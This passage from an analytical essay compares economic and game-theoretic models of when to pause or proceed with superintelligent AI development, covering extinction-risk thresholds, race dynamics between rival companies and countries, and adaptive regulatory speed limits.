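The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. In practice people could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Let k be the speed at which research shrinks the risk, so that a risk of p falls by about kp a year. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, k is about 0.105. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to

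(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

If research achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives 97 percent again. The table shows this launch point for several research speeds, along with the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
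| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast research favor an early launch. In the slow case, if the risk starts at 50 percent and research cuts it by 1 percent of its current level each year, the first year of waiting lowers it to 49.5 percent, which saves one person in 200 on average. But five people in 200 die during that year, and about half of them would have survived a launch. Waiting loses more lives than it saves, so there is no point in starting to wait.

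If research halves the risk every year, the first year of waiting removes 25 percentage points and is easily worth it. After four years the risk is about 3 percent. Another year would remove only about 1.5 points, while 2.5 percent of people would die waiting. The wait is longest in that column when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, because each added year saves enough lives to justify the delay until nine years have passed.

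On these numbers, the pause in the running example is quite ambitious. A loss of 5 points corresponds to a wait of about two years. Researchers would have to cut the danger by 29 percent a year to halve it in that time.

Under this rule, if waiting three years is best today, waiting two years will be best next year, because the risk will have fallen by then. One commenter worried that the best wait might stay at three years, so that nobody following the rule would ever launch, because next year's population will also have about 40 years left.

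If people discount the future, valuing each year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the 97 percent threshold drops to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to matter much. With a starting risk of 50 percent and research that cuts it by 1 percent a year, the same discounting changes the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

When a person should want to launch also depends on their age. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so a society that gives their interests extra weight should launch sooner.

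In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If society could also speed up development before the system is built, it often should, a strategy Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

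Bostrom's analysis favors proceeding today and pausing later. It assumes that safety research is fairly slow until the final system exists. Amodei's view of current models matters because if they already teach researchers a great deal, there is less to gain by rushing through this stage. Bostrom says, however, that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development into secret military programs.

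### Killing 97 percent of people for certain

The paper drew some angry comments. Jan Kulveit objected that people care about things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as whether their children are happy or whether the world goes on without them. He also expected others to use the paper as a vague argument for acceleration, which Bostrom agreed was plausible. Bostrom said he didn't endorse the view all things considered, and was working out what one part of a more complicated morality would imply.

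Another commenter thought that ignoring future people settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning any earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

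That answer is right, but a little concern for the future doesn't change the result much. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of her own life, and future generations would be equally valuable with or without AI. Launching now is then better than never launching if

x < 1,360/(1,400 + F).

If F is 40, so that people value humanity's whole future as much as the rest of their own lives, the threshold falls only from 97 to 94 percent. If F is 1,400, it is 49 percent, and if F is 14,000, it is about 9 percent. People would reject large gambles for the sake of future generations only if they cared more about those generations than about living another thousand years themselves. Many people might care that much, but saving for their grandchildren doesn't prove that they do.

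A third commenter found a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a plan that kills 97 percent of people for certain and gives the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would pass the same test, because average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. The commenter expected almost everyone to find this plan horrifying. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone seems even worse, because survivors of the certain plan could at least have children and rebuild.

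Bostrom replied that his simplest model covers only life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable". His later models include other considerations, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also thought there might be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to progress, even if the results were the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes.

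Those distinctions are fair, but the later models have the same problem. When Bostrom's formula favors launching at a 19 percent risk that everyone dies, it equally favors a launch that is certain to kill 19 percent of people. Adding diminishing value doesn't separate the two plans, because each person faces the same odds of dying in both. Anyone who finds one plan much worse than the other cares about something besides each person's prospects.

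### How much is unlimited wealth worth?

Bostrom's result comes from longer lives, but economists have mostly asked how much danger people should accept to become richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. Society decides how many years to run it and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption permanently. Jones says he made up these numbers to show how the tradeoff works.

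Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10 percent and loses 1 percent of all lives on average. The extra year is therefore worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. For the average American today, a year of life is worth about six. In symbols, society should stop when

u(c)/(u′(c)c) = g/δ,

where u(c) is the value of consumption c, u′(c) is the value of a little more, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk.

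As people get richer, they value additional money less relative to staying alive. How quickly this happens depends on γ, the curvature of u, which also determined whether the prospect of learning favored caution in Gollier and colleagues' model. If γ is 1, the value of consumption is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it accepts only a 2 percent chance.

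The reason is that with γ above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. If today's consumption is 1 and γ is 2, Jones's formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

In a model with bounded utility, life today is worth 6, life at ten times today's wealth is worth 6.9, and infinite wealth would raise the value only to 7. If society faced a single gamble and would otherwise stay as rich as it is now, it should accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. With logarithmic utility, the value of life has no ceiling. It reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer and keeps rising with wealth.

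If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never turn the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones thinks both figures are well within the range we can't rule out. If they are equally likely and utility is logarithmic, the best choice is to run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. Neither estimate alone would recommend that, so the answer we get by averaging over them isn't robust.

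Extra consumption benefits poorer people more, so they should be more willing to gamble, while very rich people, such as AI executives, should be especially cautious. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should turn the AI on if the yearly risk is below 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average should do so only if it is below about 0.8 percent.

Jones makes an exception for medicine. If AI helps people live longer, the benefit is measured in years of life, as the danger is, and its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. With γ at 2, someone who counts only her own years should accept a risk of up to 57 percent if AI would make her infinitely rich and double her remaining life, compared with 14 percent for the wealth alone. So Bostrom and Jones can both be right, because they are describing different benefits.

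### From 45 percent to one in 87,000

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much more cautious results. They compare an ordinary world, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year, with one where AI raises growth to 30 percent but may cause immediate extinction. They discount the future by 3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, the AI is worth building if the risk of extinction is below 45 percent. With a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the risk has to be below 0.28 percent, and with a curvature of 2, below about one in 87,000.

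With curvature of 1.5, they would build the AI even if extinction were certain to follow, as long as it came at least 196 years later.

Curvature only partly explains such low thresholds. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. An American who consumes $40,000 a year could then survive on less than a dollar a year. This makes present life look so close to perfect that even unlimited wealth can add hardly anything to it.

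We can redo their calculation using Jones's figure of six years' consumption for a year of life and leave everything else the same.

| Curvature | Highest acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

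Greater curvature still makes people more cautious, but by much less. The headline figure of 0.28 percent therefore shouldn't count for much in an argument for a halt. But 16 percent is well below some researchers' estimates of the risk, so the corrected version could still favor waiting.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with logarithmic utility, society should give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The share is so high because consumption is assumed to grow by 30 percent a year. On the same assumptions, a pause that removed the 10 percent risk would be worthwhile if it lasted less than about eight years.

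### When standing still is dangerous

In the models of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, humanity is perfectly safe if it does nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is wrong if dangerous technologies already exist, and that some technological progress is then usually safer than none.

Their argument relies on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Goff (2025) explains. We face a state risk, such as that of living with nuclear weapons, every year we stay at a given level of technology. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established. We can reduce a state risk by getting through the dangerous period faster, but inventing something sooner doesn't by itself make inventing it safer.

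Suppose humanity has to pass through ten levels of technology before it reaches a safe one, and the state risk at each level is 0.2 percent a year. The total state risk is about 18 percent if each level takes ten years, and about 9.5 percent if each takes five. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so growth can also lead people to deal with the danger sooner.

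If each new level also carries a transition risk of 1 percent, and doubling the speed leaves that risk unchanged, going faster is clearly safer. But if doubling the speed raises it to 2 percent, the total risk is about 26 percent at either speed, and going faster has no advantage. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger grows more than proportionately with the pace of experimentation. They say the safest growth rate is still above zero in that case, as long as there is any state risk.

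This is a good objection to stopping all technological progress, but hardly anyone in the AI debate wants to do that. An earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), concerns acceleration that affects every sector equally. A pause on frontier AI would slow one technology while vaccines, power stations and defenses against hackers continued to improve. That might be safer than general stagnation or general acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an exception for extreme policy failures, and people who want a pause may well think that AI policy is failing.

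State risk greatly weakens the case for very long delays. If other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and successful AI would remove them, then cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about ten years, instead of ten million. Growiec and Prettner think such dangers are much smaller. They put humanity's expected survival under natural risks alone at hundreds of thousands of years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons might reduce that by a factor of 10 or 100. At a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, the same cut in AI risk is worth a delay of about a century.

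### The models side by side

| Model | Who counts | Curvature | Safety progress | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Everyone who might ever live | None | Possible during a delay | Safety is worth very long delays |
| Bostrom, 2026 | People alive now | None in the simplest version | 0 to 99% a year | Launch below 97% risk if there is no progress; otherwise often wait months or years |
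| Jones | Present and future people | 1 to 3 | None | Accept a 33% risk with logarithmic utility, 2 to 4% with more curvature, and none if the yearly risk is 2% |
| Growiec and Prettner | Present and future people, with discounting | 0.7 to 2 | None, but they calculate what it is worth | Accept 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Anyone who benefits from civilization's survival | Makes richer societies value safety more | Comes with growth and spending | Some growth is safer than none |

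Much of the disagreement is about V, the value of a world without advanced AI when success is worth 100. With Bostrom's lifespans, V is about 3, so proceeding beats a permanent halt if the risk is below about 97 percent. With Jones's logarithmic utility and AI that makes people 55 times richer, V is 60, as in the running example, and the limit is 40 percent. If γ is 2, V is 86 even when AI makes people infinitely rich, and the limit is 14 percent.

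Some of the uncertainty in these models is factual. Biologists may find out whether aging can be cured, and developers may find out how quickly safety research reduces the danger from AI. Evidence could also improve estimates of how much AI would raise growth and how likely a nuclear war is to cause extinction.

Other parts are factual but have nothing to do with AI. Economists can estimate how much people value a year of life from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Whether a government should use that figure to weigh the risk of extinction is a moral question. As Growiec and Prettner point out, humanity can survive the deaths of individuals because others have children, so it may make sense to be more careful with the species than people are with their own lives.

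Who counts is a question of values too, and it can decide the matter even when people agree on every fact. Suppose safety research cuts the risk from AI by 10 percent a year, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year. Someone who counts only people alive now should launch once the risk from AI falls to 19 percent. Someone who counts all future generations equally should compare the progress of safety research with the yearly risk to the species, s, instead of the yearly death rate of individuals. She should wait until the risk falls to

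s/(s + k),

which is about 0.9 percent. If the risk today is 5 percent, the first person should launch immediately and the second should wait 16 years.

They should both wait if the risk is 30 percent and both launch if it is half a percent. Between about 1 and 19 percent they disagree, and no discovery about AI would change that unless it changed these numbers. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk at roughly 10 to 25 percent, and much of that range is below 19 percent.

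## How rivals change the argument

The models in the last section have one decision-maker who can start or stop AI for everybody. In reality, several companies and at least two countries are building it. The value of a joint pause depends mostly on whether people can use the time to make AI safer, but if one company or country stops alone, the value also depends on what its rivals do in the meantime and how careful they are.

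Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. Suppose you think that if you build superintelligence and your rival doesn't, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and otherwise you shape the world that follows. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither of you rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 percent, and otherwise the world that follows is somewhere between those two.

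In the running example, if you and your rival both pause, the danger falls from 50 to 10 percent, so r is 0.2. But if you would have built the AI first and your pause only lets the rival overtake you, the danger rises from 50 to 60 percent, so r is 1.2. The same pause can therefore be very effective or backfire, depending on what the rival does.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, and both prefer cooperating together to defecting together. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only as a team but can each catch a rabbit alone. Players in a stag hunt can therefore cooperate if they trust each other to do so, without the enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma requires.

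Carlsmith leaves open how much each outcome is worth, so we have to add some values. Let extinction be worth 0, a world you lead 100, a world your rival leads 40, and a shared world 70, halfway between them. If both of you rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected values are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 63 | 16 |
| You rush | 50 | 33 |

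If your rival's preferences mirror yours, the two of you are in a stag hunt, where each side does best to hold back if the other holds back and to rush if the other rushes.

To find out when rushing pays even against a cautious rival, let W be the value of a world you lead and L the value of one your rival leads. Rushing is then worth 0.5W. Holding back is worth 90 percent of the shared world, or 0.45(W + L). Rushing pays if

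0.5W > 0.45(W + L), which means W > 9L.

The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma if you think winning is more than nine times as good as losing, with extinction valued at zero. If joint restraint also loses 5 percent of the shared world's value through delay, the threshold falls to about six. That is still high, but someone who thinks life under the rival would be hardly better than extinction could easily have a ratio above it.

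*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. There, a joint pause leaves the world as it is today, winning the race is a gain of G, and doom is a loss of D. Rushing against a cautious rival pays only if the chance of doom is below

G/(G + D).

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age may value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold. How bad losing would be doesn't matter in this version, because a joint pause preserves the present world, but it matters a lot in Carlsmith's version, because there a joint pause leads to a world that you have to share with the rival.

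The race might be neither of these games. Suppose both countries build superintelligence and either one's failure could kill everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance of survival when both rush is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. If a shared world is worth 70, rushing against a rival who also rushes is worth 14, while holding back is worth 16. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does. But Carlsmith admits that some rivals may not believe in the danger, and they would rush even if they were sure that everyone else would stop.

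### Guessing what the rival will do

Usually you don't know whether your rival will hold back. Let q be the chance that it does. With the values in the table above, holding back is worth 63q + 16(1 − q) and rushing is worth 50q + 33(1 − q), so holding back is better if q is above 17/30, or about 57 percent. This threshold changes a good deal depending on how bad losing would be.

| Value of a world the rival leads (yours is worth 100) | Hold back if q is above |
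|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 20 | 84% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 60 | 37% |
| 80 | 23% |
| 100 | 11% |

In the bottom row, you don't care who wins, but you still need some confidence in the rival because you think it is more likely than you are to kill everyone. Your rival may think the same about you, and you can't both be right.

If q could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent and losing is worth 40, ignorance about what China will do doesn't favor either pausing or racing. People often argue from that ignorance that America has to race, but the conclusion follows only if China will probably rush, or if losing to China would be nearly as bad as extinction.

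These mistakes can be serious. Albert Einstein urged the United States to look into atomic bombs because he feared that Germany would build one. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes his later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

So far we have assumed that q doesn't depend on what you do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the rival can see your choice and is certain to rush if you do. Rushing is then worth 33, and holding back is better if the chance that the rival would follow your example is above about 36 percent, down from 57 percent. This gives the leader a reason to pause first and publicly, but only if the rival can tell a real pause from a fake one.

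### Worst cases for one country and for two

A country that uses maxmin chooses the option whose worst result is best. If losing is worth 40, holding back could be worth as little as 16, if the rival rushes, while rushing is worth at least 33. Under maxmin, each country should therefore rush.

Now suppose the two countries use the same rule to decide together whether to pause or race. A joint race is worth 33. They think the danger remaining under a joint pause could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the joint pause is worth 35, so they would choose to pause under maxmin.

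Each country alone had to plan for a rival that rushes while it waits. Two countries that decide together can rule that out, so maxmin can favor a joint pause even though neither country has changed its values or become more optimistic about AI. But if either might cheat, the worst case for the one that keeps its word is 16 again, and maxmin again favors racing for both. Maxmin ignores how unlikely cheating is, so a worst-case argument for a joint pause is also an argument for very good inspections.

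Minimax regret favors rushing less readily than maxmin does. If losing is worth 60 instead of 40, minimax regret favors holding back, because a country that holds back falls short of the best available choice by at most 13 points, while one that rushes could fall short by 22. Maxmin would still favor rushing, because its worst case is worth 37, compared with 24 for holding back.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

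Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the precipice* that rivals can race more when they know more about each other.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by lowering its safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful team gets a payoff of 1, a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

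If no team knows even its own skill, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Here are the results for a few cases.

| Case | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
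| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own skill still has a fair chance of winning and doesn't want to spoil the win by being careless, but a team that knows it is weak has little chance unless it cuts corners on safety. When every team's skill is public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. More teams and more enmity increase the danger in these cases. When skill matters little, publishing every team's skill is safer than letting each team know only its own, though it is safest if no team knows any team's skill.

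Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the best team always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. In their version there are two countries, and if their performance levels are a and b, the chance that the country at a wins is

e^(ma)/(e^(ma) + e^(mb)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a small lead is. Openness has two effects. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, and countries that discover they are close race harder. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. At that level, a country could raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent by giving up a tenth of its possible safety. When luck matters more than that, openness is safer.

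The "missile gap" of the late 1950s has been used to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 the United States, which had 40, had learned that the Soviets had 4. The example is weaker than it looks, because the United States still went on to build more than a thousand by 1965.

Laboratory evidence also casts some doubt on the idea that players who know they are behind will give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants often chose it even at the experiment's highest risk level. But they were playing a game, and a country facing extinction might be more careful.

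### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

A pause may depend less on how skilled a rival is than on whether it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each develop a technology until they choose to stop permanently. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, but pushing the technology forward risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms stop by a definite point if the danger becomes high enough compared with the gain from getting ahead, each knows the other is rational, and each sees immediately when the other stops.

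Stopping is harder when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The first firm to stop loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival keeps adding to the danger in the meantime. If noticing takes too long, both firms may keep racing until disaster.

Firms may also fear that their rival would never stop. In a numerical example, a race would lead to disaster after about a year on average, if we read the model's unit of time as a year. Suppose it takes two years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm is then willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is at least 17 percent likely to be rational. Between about 9 and 17 percent, the firms can both stop on an agreed date, but they might also race to disaster. Below 9 percent, they always race.

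Faster monitoring doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 percent, two firms can stop together on an agreed date as long as news that the other has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it arrives sooner, each firm is tempted to keep going past the date until it sees that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. A firm is willing to stop first only when news takes less than about seven months. A government that improved its monitoring from very slow to moderately slow might therefore make a deal less stable. The exact figures mean little because the inputs are illustrative, but the temptation to wait and see is realistic.

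*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow, pause and restart AI development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when AI is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, a permanent race is not stable. So firms may cooperate better over a very dangerous technology than over a slightly dangerous one, as long as they know which kind they have. Deals are harder to sustain when firms can keep their latest models internal, as AI companies already do, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond.

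### More companies and common rules

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the danger rises.

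In the model, once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. A company's decision to race therefore doesn't show that it thinks p is low. Limits on computing power could also backfire when there are few firms, because firms spend some of their resources on safety, and giving each of them more can make AI safer.

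A company that can credibly commit to going slower may get its rivals to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that rivals may respond, but finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule covering every company. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project's illustrative case, so the size of the drop is much less certain than its direction.

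Gan also finds that the companies would slow down to the coordinated pace if each published all its capability research immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, because publishing methods removes a company's lead, whereas announcing the lead lets rivals judge how hard to race. In practice, companies would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

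### Can anyone agree to slow down?

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Both answers are encouraging, but they don't show whether the two men are in a prisoner's dilemma, because people in one also prefer joint restraint to a race. It would be more revealing to know whether they would keep to a pause that they could secretly break.

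The companies have since agreed to voluntary safety measures, but not to a pause. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, and expects the race to continue. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the danger in Gan's scenario would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

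Companies that want to go further can't simply make a private deal, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. A law that limited how fast every company could develop AI would avoid this problem and also deal with cheating, though only within one country.

The leading country in AI has some room to slow down alone. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates its lead over its closest rival at four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If safety research halves the danger every year, the leader could halve it before losing its lead, and a joint pause of three years would cut it by seven eighths. These lead times are judgments, and a leader can't be sure how far behind a secretive rival is.

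The evidence that China would join a pause is thin. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" risks from AI. The speech is slight evidence that China's leaders are aware of the problem, but a leader can mention a danger and still intend to build the technology first. Carlsmith thinks a deal would be difficult but worth attempting. Countries have already agreed to inspections of chemical weapons and nuclear material, and frontier AI depends on large numbers of chips from a specialized supply chain, so inspectors could count the chips. He also warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that expects its rival to rush has a reason to rush too, and its rival can see it doing so.

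Uncertainty may make it easier for rivals to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that are unsure whether superintelligence is possible. In the model, moderate doubt makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because neither state is confident that it could win by racing. This reason for restraint weakens as AI improves and governments become more confident that superintelligence can be built.

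## Rules that adjust to evidence

A government that chooses to pause or proceed this year doesn't have to make the same choice next year. It could set a rule in advance that limits how fast companies develop AI and adjusts the limit as people learn more, much as some highways lower their speed limits in fog. Several rules of this kind exist for AI. They differ mainly in which unknown they account for and which ones they rule out by assumption.

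### A speed limit that moves

In the model of Koh and Sanguanmoo, a firm can scale a technology up but never back down, and it learns both by doing and by waiting. Society gains from every increase in scale if the technology is safe and loses from every increase if it is dangerous. The firm wants to expand more than society does, because it escapes part of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains. The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't see what the firm has learned or how reckless it is.

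The regulator first works out what she would do if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. Her plan covers every kind of news. For example, she might expand a little now, and next year expand more if the news is good and not at all if it is bad. She then sets the firm's legal maximum at each date to the level in her plan, and charges the firm nothing for staying within it. This rule is the adaptive speed limit, and a pause is the special case in which the firm may not expand at all.

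The planner changes the cap as new evidence changes her plan. Nobody can reverse an increase in scale, so keeping the level low today leaves her free to stop there later. Good news makes that option less valuable, so she raises the cap, but after bad news she can only leave it where it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee. Society does at least as well on average as it would under the regulator's own plan, whatever the firm knows and however reckless it is. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then nobody can improve on her plan.

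Suppose each step up in scale brings a gain of 1 point if the technology is safe and a loss of 3 if it is dangerous, and the firm bears only a third of the loss. Society should expand if the chance of danger is below 25 percent, but the firm wants to expand if that chance is below 50 percent. The regulator puts the chance at 20 percent and allows one step, which is worth 0.2 points to society on average.

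Suppose the firm has run private tests. If the results are equally likely to leave its risk estimate at 0 or 40 percent, the firm takes the step either way, and society's average payoff is still 0.2. If they leave the estimate at 60 percent a third of the time and at 0 otherwise, the firm stops after the bad result, and society's average payoff rises to 0.67. The firm's private information can help society here but can't hurt it, because any result bad enough to stop a reckless firm would also have stopped a careful regulator.

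A promise about future policy does little good if the regulator will later want to break it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another rule would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. The plain cap is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Taxing expansion below the cap weakens the guarantee, since a firm with no special knowledge might stop too soon. Paying firms to expand up to the cap needn't weaken it, but the regulator would later want to cancel the payments because they encourage firms to keep expanding after bad news.

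"Worst case" here covers what firms know and want, but not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator and the firm start with the same known probability that the technology is dangerous, and there are only two possible states. With the numbers above, a regulator who starts at 20 percent allows the step and one who starts at 30 percent forbids it, and each limit is optimal given her starting probability. People who disagree about this probability will therefore disagree about the speed limit too. The regulator also survives every outcome, like the planners in Gans's and Pindyck's models.

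The result also applies to research that makes a dangerous technology safe over time, so it can cover a pause meant to buy time as well as one meant to gather information. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They think the pause proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because we have since learned a great deal from scaling up.

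### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

Gan studies a regulator who knows how dangerous AI would be without safety research but doesn't know how productive that research is. In the running example, this is close to knowing p but not r.

A lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A regulator wants to promise both a risk ceiling, which limits the danger in any single month, and a deadline, which limits how many months late any milestone may arrive, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead. If safety research turns out to be weak, the ceiling may force years of delay and break the deadline.

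Gan measures danger by the hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. Add up the hazard over the whole period and call the total H. The chance of getting through a very short stretch is 1 minus the hazard in that stretch, and multiplying all these chances together gives e^(−H). The probability of a catastrophe at some point is therefore

1 − e^(−H).

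A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard (H) of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

The scenario covers the same 18 months of full-speed development as Gan's model of racing companies, ending with AI that outperforms top experts, and the deadline allows 12 more months. If researchers had no safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so they would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab uses all its computing power for safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months. If research were only half as productive as in Gan's central case, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

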